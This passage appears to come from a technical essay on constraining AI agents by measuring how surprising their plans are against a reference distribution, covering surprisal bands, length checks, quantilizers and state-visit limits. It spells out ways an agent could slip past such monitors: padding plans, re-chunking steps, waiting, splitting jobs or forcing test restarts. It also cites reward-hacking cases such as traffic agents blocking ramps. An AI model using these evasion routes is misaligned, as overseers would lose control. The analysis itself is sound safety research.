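4. The planner adds the allowed action with the best score to the plan and starts again.

An empty phrase has no tokens to average, so the planner cannot use this score to compare stopping with acting. It stops when it reaches a maximum number of steps, when more than half of the candidate phrases are empty, or when the best score falls below a threshold. Huang and colleagues found that some plans ended too early, partly because the simulator lacked an action that the task needed. GPT-3's plans averaged 7.4 steps under this procedure, compared with 9.7 for plans written by people.

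*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for a robot in an office kitchen. Each step is one skill from a fixed list, and each skill has a short label, such as "pick up the apple". A language model calculates the probability of each whole label, given the instruction and the earlier steps. SayCan multiplies this by an estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed in the current situation, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. Stopping is also an option, labelled "done", and choosing it ends the plan. Stopping cannot fail, but Ahn and colleagues fixed its success estimate at 0.1 so that it would be chosen when no other skill was feasible. This is equivalent to adding 3.3 bits to the surprisal of "done".

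SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions, but for only 73% of those that needed many steps. Most failures on the long tasks came from stopping early, for example after bringing one of two objects. Whole-label probabilities favor short labels, so the shortness of "done" may have contributed, though Ahn and colleagues did not test this. With no examples in the prompt, the model planned 52% of test instructions correctly if it did not have to end the plan, but only 10% if it did. With 17 examples, it reached 88% either way. A misspelled label or "a" in place of "an" could also distort the scores.

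*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) avoids the length bias by having the model write four candidate steps, label them A to D, and add a fifth option for "not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, so every option is one token long regardless of how the step is worded. However, the candidates the model writes now determine what can count as a step.

### Steps in current agents

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop of current coding agents, which no longer pick from a fixed list of skills. The model reads the conversation so far, reasons, and either calls one or more tools, such as a command line or a file editor, or gives a final answer. The program adds the tools' results to the conversation and calls the model again. A step is one model call together with the tool calls it makes, and the loop ends when a step returns a final answer.

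Zhu and colleagues collected about 357,000 such steps from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their own work. The size of a step varied enormously:

| Per step | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written, Claude Code | 252 | 1,671 | 6,571 |
| Tokens written, Codex | 184 | 939 | 3,508 |
| Time the model took | 4.9 seconds | 20.2 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
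| Time the tools took | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.2 minutes |

The 99th-percentile step was 26 times as long as the median step for Claude Code and 19 times as long for Codex. Codex also took many steps of about 40 tokens, often just to wait for an earlier command to finish. An every-step band with a fixed tolerance would apply the same standard to such a step as to a program of several thousand tokens.

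The software around the model also affects the size of a step. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran GLM-5.3-Flash in three agent programs. The model's input grew by 937 tokens per step in Claude Code, 681 in OpenCode and 648 in mini-SWE-agent, mostly because the programs keep different amounts of the model's earlier text. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining several tool calls into one to save time. This would give an agent fewer, larger steps, which would change the verdicts of both bands even if the agent did the same work.

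The agent has the same freedom. It can issue a hundred commands one at a time, or put them in a script and run the script as a single step. If the rule lets the agent decide what counts as a step, the agent can search for a way of dividing its plan that makes the plan acceptable, as well as searching among different plans.

### Possible fixed units

The designer could take this choice away by fixing a unit in advance. Bytes are the easiest to count. *TokEval* (2026) recommends bits per byte for comparing language models because a text has the same number of bytes whatever the tokenizer. This works well for a fixed text, but a planner writes its own text and can lower the average surprisal per byte by adding predictable filler, such as comments in a program, longer names or lengthy explanations of each command. A command's length in bytes is also a poor guide to its importance, since eight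 characters can be enough to delete all of a user's files.

Elapsed time does not depend on wording, but an agent can lower its average surprisal per second by waiting. If people often wait an hour for a program to finish, the wait adds little surprisal but spreads a 20-bit action over 3,600 more seconds. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, and these calls made up 85% of the total tool time, so an average per second would mostly reflect waiting. If each second had its own surprisal limit instead, an agent that works faster than people could exceed it because it takes more actions per second. The agent could then meet the limit by slowing down, without changing what it does.

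Counting effects on the world comes closer to what the designer cares about. If one step is one bucketful of water reaching the cauldron, neither longer wording nor waiting adds steps. But the designer must decide which effects to count and how to group them. An agent that switches on a pump causes one effect if the rule counts switches and thousands if it counts bucketfuls. Effects the designer didn't list, such as water draining into the cellar, would not count.

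Grouping actions by their effect can also hide how the effect was achieved. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings is harmless when the wordings lead to the same behavior, but adding up the probabilities of different ways to fill a cauldron is not. Suppose people fill it with buckets 90% of the time and by breaking open a water main one time in a million. If the designer groups actions only by whether the cauldron ends up full, both plans have a surprisal of at most 0.15 bits. Breaking the main has a surprisal of 20 bits only if the designer counts it as a separate action.

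## How the tolerance should change with length

A total limit allows the same deviation from the expected surprisal at every length, while an average band allows a deviation proportional to the number of steps. When steps are independent, the chance variation in a plan's total surprisal grows with the square root of the number of steps. A third option is a tolerance that grows at this rate, which means dividing the deviation by √n instead of by 1 or n.

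### Varentropy and the square root

Information theorists call the variance of surprisal the varentropy. For a single draw with entropy H it is

σ² = Σ p · (−log₂ p − H)²

Kontoyiannis and Verdú (2012) point out in *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* that the varentropy is zero only if all possible outcomes are equally probable. In that case, all plans of the same length have the same surprisal, so no limit on surprisal can separate them.

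Suppose the designer of a test for the example model already knows a plan's length, so that only the choice of actions is uncertain. The actions then have surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, with an expected value of 1.75. The varentropy is

0.5 × 0.75² + 0.25 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 1.25² = 0.69 bits squared

and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.83 bits. Variances of independent draws add up, so the total over n actions has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n.

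Kontoyiannis and Verdú also give a central limit result. The difference between the total surprisal and its expected value, divided by √n, approaches a normal distribution with variance σ². About 95% of long plans have a total within two standard deviations, or 2σ√n, of the expected total. The Berry–Esseen bound, which they cite, limits the error of this approximation at a finite length. In the example model, the approximate probability that a plan's total falls below any given value is off by at most 6 percentage points at 100 actions and 0.6 at 10,000.

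| Actions | Two standard deviations of the total (bits) | The same per action (bits) | Deviation allowed by an average tolerance of 0.25 (bits) | Share of the model's plans of this length that a fixed 17-bit band rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.5 | none |
| 100 | 17 | 0.17 | 25 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 52 | 0.052 | 250 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 166 | 0.017 | 2,500 | 84% |

A fixed band of 17 bits on each side works well at 100 actions but rejects about 84% of the model's own plans at 10,000. The fixed average tolerance equals two standard deviations at 44 actions. It is too strict for shorter plans and becomes far too loose for longer ones, allowing 30 standard deviations at 10,000 actions.

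Unless the varentropy is zero, a test of total surprisal must allow more slack for longer plans if it is to keep accepting most of the model's long plans. The slack per step can still shrink toward zero, which greatly reduces the dilution that an average band permits. If all the other actions are ordinary, the square-root band accepts one strange action of up to 18 bits in a plan of 100 actions and up to 168 bits in a plan of 10,000. The average band accepts up to 37 bits in the shorter plan and about 3,750 in the longer one.

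The improvement mostly disappears if the agent chooses its padding. Each A is 0.75 bits below the expected surprisal, and a test of the final total lets the agent use the accumulated difference to offset a strange action. With 99 A's around it, a strange action can have 93 bits of surprisal and still pass under the square-root band, compared with 111 under the average band.

### Checking after every step

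A planner can also compare the running total with its expected value after every step, which lets it stop a plan early. But each check is another chance to reject a good plan by accident, so the band has to be wider than for a single check at the end.

The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far the running total strays. According to Kontoyiannis and Verdú's version for surprisal, the deviation of an unending plan keeps coming back to about

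σ √(2n ln ln n)

in both directions, and only finitely often exceeds this by any fixed percentage. Measured in standard deviations, the boundary is √(2 ln ln n), which is 1.7 at 100 steps, 2.1 at 10,000 and 2.5 at a billion. It grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit. A band that stays at two standard deviations, or at any other fixed number, will therefore eventually reject every unending plan that the model itself generates.

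The law applies only in the limit, and a designer needs a boundary with a known error rate. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives one for averages. Multiplied by the number of steps t, it becomes a boundary for the total:

1.7σ √(t · (ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)))

Here α is the probability that a plan from the model ever crosses the boundary. With α at 5%, the boundary in the example model is 33 bits at 100 actions and 349 bits at 10,000, or about 4.0 and 4.2 standard deviations. Checking after every step roughly doubles the width of the band, but the number of standard deviations hardly grows as the plan gets longer.

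This formula is only approximate for short plans. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) lists boundaries that hold from the first step, provided the terms are independent and their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The example model meets this condition because the surprisals of its actions span only 2 bits. Of the listed boundaries that come with figures, the tightest allows 39 bits at 100 actions and 409 bits at 10,000.

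No boundary is best at every length. All the checks share the same 5%, so a boundary that is tighter for long plans must be looser for short ones. A designer who expects plans of 20 to 100 steps should choose a boundary that is tight in that range, even if it is looser than necessary at 10,000 steps.

Running checks also limit how much low surprisal an agent can build up before a strange action. Under the boundary that holds from the first step, a row of A's fails at the 26th A. The running total can be at most one boundary width below its expected value before the strange action and at most one width above it afterward, so the action's surprisal can exceed its own expected value by at most about two widths.

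| Actions in the plan | Largest strange action, one check at the end (bits) | Largest strange action, checks after every step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 79 |
| 10,000 | about 7,700 | about 820 |

At 100 actions the running checks make little difference, because the wider band cancels most of their benefit. They matter much more for very long plans.

### Steps that depend on one another

The steps of a real plan depend on one another. Kontoyiannis and Verdú prove both their results for Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next step. They replace σ² with the varentropy rate, which is the variance of the total surprisal divided by n, in the limit of large n.

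A designer cannot generally find this rate by averaging the varentropy of the single steps. For example, the randomly moving chess king is equally likely to make any legal move, so each move from a given square has zero varentropy. Yet the total surprisal of its walks varies, because some walks spend more time at the edge, where the king has fewer moves to choose from. *Fundamental Limits of Lossless Data Compression with Side Information* (2019) splits the varentropy of a choice made in a random context into the average varentropy within each context and the variance of the entropy between contexts. For a single move of the king, only the second part is nonzero.

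Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2020), in *Sharp Second-Order Pointwise Asymptotics for Lossless Compression with Side Information*, extend both results to surprisal given a second, known sequence, which for a planner could be a record of the circumstances at each step. Their theorems cover many Markov chains, as well as processes with longer memory if the influence of the past fades quickly enough. One condition is that a measure of dependence between events d steps apart must shrink at least as fast as d^(−336). Kontoyiannis and Verdú, who use the same condition, call it fairly weak because Markov chains meet it easily, but say it may be hard to verify. Plans can easily violate it, for example when the first step decides which of two jobs the agent does and that choice affects every later step.

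The equipartition proof by Mudireddy and colleagues requires none of these conditions and also yields a square-root rule. They show that each step's deviation from its expected value is uncorrelated with all earlier deviations, however strongly the steps depend on one another. The variances therefore still add up, and if each step's surprisal stays below some maximum, the standard deviation of the total grows no faster than √n.

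However, they do not prove that the deviations follow a normal distribution, and leave a central limit version to future work. Without it, the designer has only Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most 1/k² of cases lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. The limit is 25% for two standard deviations, and lowering it to 5% requires about 4.5 standard deviations. In practice the deviations look smaller. Mudireddy and colleagues generated texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, some of them 10,240 tokens long. In all the examples they show, the average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy along the text, even where very long texts became repetitive or ungrammatical.

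*Experimental Studies Demonstrating the Application of Asymptotic Equipartition Properties* (Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll, 2026) extended the tests to 583 generated texts from several models, including some with more than 15,000 tokens. The average surprisal of long texts again settled within two standard deviations of the expected value. In another 444 comparisons, one model scored text that another had written. The average surprisal was often several standard deviations above the expected value, even when the two models were different sizes of Gemma. These comparisons are closer to a planner's situation, because the reference distribution is only an approximate model of the people whose plans it describes.

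### When the expected value is wrong

A small error in the expected surprisal of each action adds up in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds any tolerance that grows with √n. If people's plans have δ bits more surprisal per action than the designer expects, the accumulated error in the example model exceeds two standard deviations after (1.66/δ)² actions, and the band then rejects most of people's own plans. This happens after about 1,100 actions for an error of 0.05 bits per action, and after about 27,500 for an error of 0.01 bits.

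Language models have shown much larger errors than these. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares four models' surprisal on real text with their surprisal on their own long outputs. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own, a difference of about 1.4 bits per step. The smallest gap was 0.3 bits, for another Transformer. The entropy of each new word started near the right value and rose as the generated text got longer. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, a model with a very small average prediction error can still have a badly wrong entropy rate over long outputs.

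Newer models have the same problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested four model families from 2023 and 2024, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 encyclopedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token kept rising in the models' continuations, while surprisal per token on the human-written originals stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end.

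Larger models were only slightly better at prose. In the two newer families, the gap was roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. In the older families, size made almost no difference for prose. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a generator goes off course whenever it produces something it saw only once in training. Human language has so many rare words and ideas that more training data keeps adding new ones. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

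These were base models, trained only to predict text. Training them to follow instructions made them worse at predicting human text and lowered their entropy. In the largest models, entropy fell below the right level. If a designer samples from a base model to estimate the expected surprisal at step 1,000, the estimate will be too high, and people's real plans will seem suspiciously predictable. With an instruction-tuned model, the estimate may be too low, and the same plans may seem too surprising.

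One solution is to add an allowance for the error, which makes the tolerance δn + 2σ√n. With δ at 0.05 bits, the tolerance is 22 bits at 100 actions and 666 bits at 10,000, of which the allowance contributes 500. The slack per step then levels off at 0.05 bits instead of shrinking to zero, so strange actions can again be diluted in long plans, at one fifth of the rate that an average tolerance of 0.25 bits permits. For very long plans, the accuracy of the reference distribution therefore affects how closely a designer can check the agent more than the square-root rule does.

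Another solution is to restart the test when the statistics change. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) does this in a test that decides, as a language model writes, when its answer has enough support. The test restarts when it detects a trend in the entropy, each time with a smaller share of the permitted error. If the total is 5%, the first three shares are 3.0%, 0.8% and 0.3%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many restarts there are. This is risky for a planner because a restart also discards the deviations so far, so an agent that could make the entropy drift on purpose could erase them before taking a strange action.

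### Testing the length separately

The square-root rule takes the length of the plan as given. Like the average band, it accepts an ordinary plan of 400 actions, even though the example model generates plans that long only about one time in a billion. A designer therefore needs a separate test of length.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) defines "canopy entropy" as the expected sum of the entropies of all steps until the output ends. The paper shows that this equals the entropy of the length plus the entropy of the content given the length. In the example model, the 39 bits consist of 5.7 bits for the length and 33.3 bits for the choice of actions.

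Although the length contributes only 15% of the entropy, it causes 99% of the variance in total surprisal between plans. A plan's total is thus mostly a measure of its length, and unusual content hardly shows in it. The surprisal of a single plan splits in the same way:

−log₂ p(plan) = −log₂ p(length) − log₂ p(plan | length)

The designer can then ask two questions:

1. Is the length plausible? Accept it if at least 1% of plans from the reference distribution are this long or longer, and at least 1% are this short or shorter.
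2. Is the content plausible for a plan of this length? Accept it if its surprisal given the length is within two standard deviations of the expected value for that length.

In the example model, the first check accepts plans with up to 89 actions. This includes the empty plan, because 5% of all plans are empty. Together, the two checks reject about 5% of the model's plans, whereas the 80-bit cap rejected 12% and the average band rejected more than a third.

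| Plan | 80-bit cap | Average band, tolerance 0.25 | Length check | Content check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary actions | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 400 ordinary actions | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 70 A's | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| One action of 75 bits | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| "A, A, C" 29 times | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
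| 19 A's and one action of 20 bits | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The first, third and fourth plans all have a total surprisal between 77 and 80 bits, so the cap cannot distinguish them. The two-part test accepts the ordinary plan and rejects the other two. It also rejects the plan of 400 actions, which the average band accepts.

The last two plans pass both checks. Repeating "A, A, C" keeps the content so close to its expected surprisal that the content check would not reject it before about 400 actions, so the limit of about 60 buckets comes from the length check alone. In the last plan, the A's again offset the high surprisal of a strange action. If the other 19 actions were ordinary, the content check would reject the 20-bit action, as it would at every length that the length check permits. The two-part test therefore needs a separate limit on the surprisal of single steps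 when an agent selects its padding.

### Expected values that depend on length

In the example model, the expected surprisal of the content is 1.75 bits per action at every length. Cheng and colleagues checked whether entropy per token is similarly constant in real models, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of four tasks, they gave every model 100 prompts and drew 100 outputs per prompt, each up to 4,000 tokens long. They calculated the correlation between length and entropy per token among outputs for the same prompt.

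| Task | Correlation, three base models | Correlation, three instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.27 to −0.02 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Coding | −0.41 to −0.27 | 0.26 to 0.61 |
| Sentence completion | −0.26 to 0.06 | −0.29 to 0.52 |
| Stories | −0.27 to −0.17 | −0.13 to 0.16 |

In most base models, longer outputs were more predictable per token. Instruction tuning raised the correlation between length and surprisal per token in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often enough to reverse its sign. With a correlation of 0.61, as in the tuned Qwen model's programs, a single expected surprisal per token would be too low for most long programs and too high for most short ones. The content check would then tend to reject good plans that are very long or very short because of their length rather than their strangeness.

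The designer can avoid this by estimating the expected value and standard deviation separately for each range of lengths. But long plans are rare, so there is the least data for the lengths where the estimate matters most. On average, only one in 100 plans drawn from the example model has 90 or more actions. A planner that checks after every step has another problem because it doesn't yet know how long the plan will be. It can use the expected values along the plan instead, but these depend on the plan's earlier actions, which makes loops more likely to pass the check.

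### Lengths for new tasks

The length check is only as accurate as the length distribution it uses. For a familiar job, the designer can count how many steps people took. For a new one, the designer has to rely on the reference distribution's stop probabilities, and small errors in these have a large effect on the length limit. If the example model's stop probability were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the same 1% rule would accept plans of up to 458 actions instead of 89.

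Uncertainty about the task has almost the same effect. Suppose the designer thinks a new job has a 90% chance of being like those in the example model and a 10% chance of being much larger, with a stop probability of 0.005. In the combined distribution, 1% of plans have 459 actions or more, so the limit rises to 459 even if the job is small. Accounting for the uncertainty therefore makes the limit very loose, but ignoring it may cut off plans that the task needs.

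Length data from one system may also be misleading for another. Cheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally wrote longer outputs than their base models. After tuning, Gemma's entropy per token fell sharply, but its stories became so much longer that their total entropy rose by 29%. Many of the tuned model's normal stories would have counted as too long under the base model's length distribution.

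The agent can also get around the length check by dividing a job of 400 actions into five plans of 80, each of which passes. To prevent this, the designer would have to apply the check to the whole job, which means deciding where one job ends and the next begins.

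## Limiting how a policy departs from the reference distribution

A filter on surprisal lets the agent choose the same plan every time, as long as that plan passes. The example model produces any particular ordinary plan of 19 actions about twice in a trillion draws, but an agent that prefers this plan will always carry it out. A designer can instead limit how far the agent's policy, its rule for choosing plans, departs from the reference distribution as a whole. The policy then draws plans at random, and the limit restricts how much more likely it can make any plan than the reference distribution does.

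### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, the idea that Yudkowsky credits alongside his list, chooses at random from the best fraction q of the reference distribution. It works in three steps:

1. Rank all plans by the agent's utility function, best first.
2. Go down the list until the plans' reference probabilities add up to q, and discard the rest.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they sum to one, and draw a plan.

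If the last plan would push the sum past q, the agent counts only enough of that plan's probability to reach q. With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, the agent comes closer to always taking the best plan the distribution can produce.

Write P for the reference distribution and Q for the quantilizer's. A discarded plan has Q(x) = 0, a fully kept plan has Q(x) = P(x)/q, and the last plan has at most that much. So Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for every plan. Summing over all the plans in which some event E happens gives

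Q(E) ≤ P(E) / q

A q-quantilizer makes no event more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so the expected value of any non-negative cost is also at most 1/q times as high. *New paper*, a 2015 summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, states that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

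The table applies the limit to the example model with q = 0.001. For the third row, the model has an extra action with a probability of one in a million at each draw.

| Event | Chance under the reference distribution | Highest chance under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more actions | 0.6% | no limit |
| 400 or more actions | 1.2 in a billion | 1.2 in a million |
| The one-in-a-million action occurs | 0.002% | 2% |
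| 20 or more actions, all of them A | 3.3 in 100 million | 33 in a million |

A single limit on how a policy departs from the reference distribution restricts overlong plans, strange actions and long runs of the same action, whereas each band on surprisal misses at least one of these. But it limits only probabilities, and even a 2% chance of a very strange action may be too high.

If the broom wants as many buckets as possible and each A is a bucket, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 draws from the plans with the most A's. The broom then fetches at least 69 buckets and about 78 on average, roughly as many as the 80-bit cap allowed. The probability that it fetches more than 200 is about two in a million, and the probability of an endless plan is zero.

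*Quantilization*, a topic page on LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, but a common technique called best-of-N sampling comes close. It draws N candidates from a model and returns the one that scores best. For any set of outputs, the chance that the winner is in the set is at most the chance that at least one candidate is, which is at most N times the chance for a single draw. Best-of-1,000 can therefore make any set of outputs at most 1,000 times as likely as it is under the model, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

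The limit also covers plans that delegate the work. An agent satisfied with any good enough plan might build a second, more ruthless agent, since that is often an effective way to reach a goal. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if the reference distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. A quantilizer is also unlikely to switch on a pump that nobody will turn off, if people rarely do that.

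### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee on harm achieves higher expected utility. Suppose the designer knows only that people's plans cause at most k units of unscored harm on average. In the worst case, all of that harm comes from the plan whose probability the agent has increased by the largest factor. If that factor is 1/q, the agent causes k/q units on average. To guarantee no more than k/q, the agent therefore can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people. The agent gets the most utility within this limit by raising the probability of the best plan as far as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

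By this standard, a filter gives a very weak guarantee. An agent that always carries out one plan with a surprisal of 39 bits makes that plan 2^39 (about 550 billion) times more likely than it is under the reference distribution. Under an 80-bit cap, the factor can reach 2^80. Subtracting a penalty for surprisal from the utility has the same weakness, because the agent still usually chooses a single plan.

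The theorem takes the reference distribution as given. If a learned imitator assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to permanently switching to reward-seeking, as the argument by Cohen and colleagues suggests it might, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could make that switch every time.

Another assumption is that the unscored effects are all harmful. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If plans can also have unlimited unscored benefits, people's plans may look harmless on average only because large benefits offset large harms. A quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. When neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation guarantees anything. When harms have a known maximum but benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization, never from a quantilizer in between.

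Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the true score. One rewarded a car for being far to the right when it was really supposed to reach a finish line quickly. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when it was supposed to hop. The third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Neural networks learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of several hundred to several thousand recorded human games.

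Agents trained to maximize the stated reward found the loopholes, and all the quantilizers had better true scores than those agents. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. These results are weak evidence about exact quantilizers, because the networks just approximated one and only the pinball game met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee.

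### Once per plan or once per step

The guarantee depends on whether the designer applies the quantilizer once to whole plans, as in the calculations above, or at every step. An agent that quantilizes at every step ranks the possible next steps and draws from the best fraction q. Each step then becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the reference distribution, and these factors multiply, so a plan of n steps can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely.

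Suppose the agent always ranks the end symbol last.

| Where the quantilizer applies | q | Highest chance of 400 or more actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the reference distribution) | – | 1.2 in a billion |
| Whole plan | 0.95 | 1.3 in a billion |
| Whole plan | 0.001 | 1.2 in a million |
| Every step | 0.99 | 68 in a billion |
| Every step | 0.96 | 1.5% |
| Every step | 0.95 | 100% |

With q = 0.95, the quantilizer always drops the end symbol, as nucleus sampling does at the same threshold, so the plan never ends. At each step, the agent discards only the worst 5% of outcomes, and no action's probability rises by a factor of more than 1.053. Over 400 steps, this factor compounds to about 800 million.

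A designer could offset the compounding by using q^(1/n) at each step. To match a whole-plan q of 0.001, the agent could discard only the worst 1.7% of outcomes at each step of a 400-step plan, or the worst 0.07% at each step of a 10,000-step plan. The designer would have to know the number of steps in advance, and the agent would have almost no freedom at any single step, even where a little more would help a lot. Splitting actions into smaller steps would also change the result, whereas a whole-plan quantilizer depends only on the probabilities of whole plans.

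### Repeated games

Applying a single limit to everything the agent does can be stricter than necessary. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where an agent faces a series of similar decisions. Taylor considered a series of independent games in which the total utility and total cost are the sums of the utilities and costs of the individual games.

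Suppose an agent plays 100 separate games, and in each one people have a 10% chance of making an excellent move, so they make 10 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 applied to the whole series draws from the best tenth of people's series, which have at least 14 excellent moves and average about 15.5. A quantilizer with the same q applied to each game separately makes an excellent move in all 100.

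Both agents have the same guarantee on total cost if the total is the sum of the games' costs. The expected cost of each game is at most 10 times that of people's play, so the expected total is too. The second agent makes some series of moves 10^100 times more likely, but this doesn't affect the bound when cost depends only on single moves.

The broom's task does not have this property. Each bucket is harmless on its own, but four hundred together flood the workshop, so the harm cannot be assigned to separate games. A designer who quantilizes at every step because each step looks harmless would have no guarantee against the flood. Quantilizing the whole plan gives a guarantee in both cases, but it loses much of the possible benefit when the steps are independent.

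MIRI says that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The ranking may then mostly reflect those extreme effects rather than how well a plan does its job.

### Limiting visits to states

Some designs avoid compounding by limiting where the agent ends up rather than what it does at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent whose observed reward is wrong in a few states, such as a robot that gets an inflated reward for standing in the shower. If the agent can stay in any state, it picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. Suppose 100 states qualify and at most 5 are corrupt. Even if the corrupt states are worth nothing, the expected true reward is at least 95% of δ. An agent that chose the highest observed reward might always pick a corrupt state. The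 95% figure does not depend on how many steps the agent needs to reach its chosen state.

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control, from 2018, handles the more general case in which the agent keeps moving between states. It uses a finite Markov decision process, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Every state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty P(s), which is never negative. Both accumulate over time, with step t weighted by (1 − λ)λᵗ. The discount λ is slightly below one, so later steps count for less. For a policy π, let Z_π(s) be the share of time, weighted the same way, that the agent spends in state s.

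The designer assumes only that the reference policy σ has an average penalty of at most 1. The agent then maximizes its reward minus η times its penalty, for the worst penalty that fits this assumption. The worst case again puts all the penalty in one place, the state whose share of time the agent has raised by the largest factor. There the penalty can be as high as 1/Z_σ(s), so the agent's average penalty is Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s). The agent therefore maximizes

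average reward − η · max Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

The largest ratio of visits plays the same role as 1/q in an ordinary quantilizer. But here the agent usually can't sample only from the best fraction of states, because it has to travel through some states to reach others. Kosoy proves that the agent needs to know only its current state to choose its next action, although it may have to choose at random. An algorithm can find the value of the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

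### How the discount limits length

Quantilal control has no separate rule for length. An unending plan is allowed, and the discount determines how much its later steps matter.

Suppose the state records only whether the agent is fetching water or has finished, and people stop with probability 0.05 after each bucket. An agent that fetches water forever spends all its time in the first state. People also spend some of their weighted time there, so the ratio is finite:

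(1 − 0.95λ) / (1 − λ)

| Discount λ | Visit ratio for fetching forever | Weight of everything after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 1.2 in a billion |
| 0.99 | 5.95 | 1.8% |
| 0.999 | 51 | 67% |
| 0.9999 | 501 | 96% |

If the designer allows a ratio of up to 10, the agent may fetch water forever at a discount of 0.99 but not at 0.999. The ratio is low at 0.95 because the calculation gives almost no weight to rewards or damage after 400 steps. That discount removes most of the agent's reason to keep fetching water, but the workshop still floods if the agent continues. A designer who cares about damage at step 5,000 needs a discount close enough to one to give that step significant weight.

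The choice of states matters as much. Suppose the state also records how many buckets have been drawn so far, up to the 1,000 that the well holds. People and the agent can then reach the state "400 buckets" only at the four-hundredth step, so the discount cancels out of the ratio. If the agent may visit no state more than 1,000 times as often as people do, its chance of reaching 400 buckets is at most 1.2 in a million at any discount, the same limit as for a whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.001. Leaving the bucket count out of the state amounts to assuming that the four-hundredth bucket does no more harm than the first.

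### Experiments on actions and visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares, in theory and in simulations, limits on how far a policy's visits to states and actions depart from a reference policy's with limits on how far its choice of actions in each state does. The agent maximizes a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants. Among the states and actions that the reference policy visits, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

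Traffic control is one example. When people drive normally, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys. An agent that maximizes average speed has its cars block the entrances to a highway, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on an entrance ramp, so the agent has moved into situations where average speed is no longer a good proxy for short journeys.

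They measure the departure by the chi-squared divergence χ². For each state and action the agent visits, take the ratio of its visits to the reference policy's and subtract one, then average over the agent's own visits. Their main theorem, with both gains in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy, is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent visits nothing more than 10 times as often as the reference policy does. Then χ² is at most 9, and the true reward must improve if the proxy gain exceeds 1.8 standard deviations. This condition is demanding, since the average of the top 10% of a normal distribution is only about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The theorem covers the worst case, so a smaller proxy gain may still improve the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026)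 notes that the method holds the agent closer to the reference policy when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true reward.

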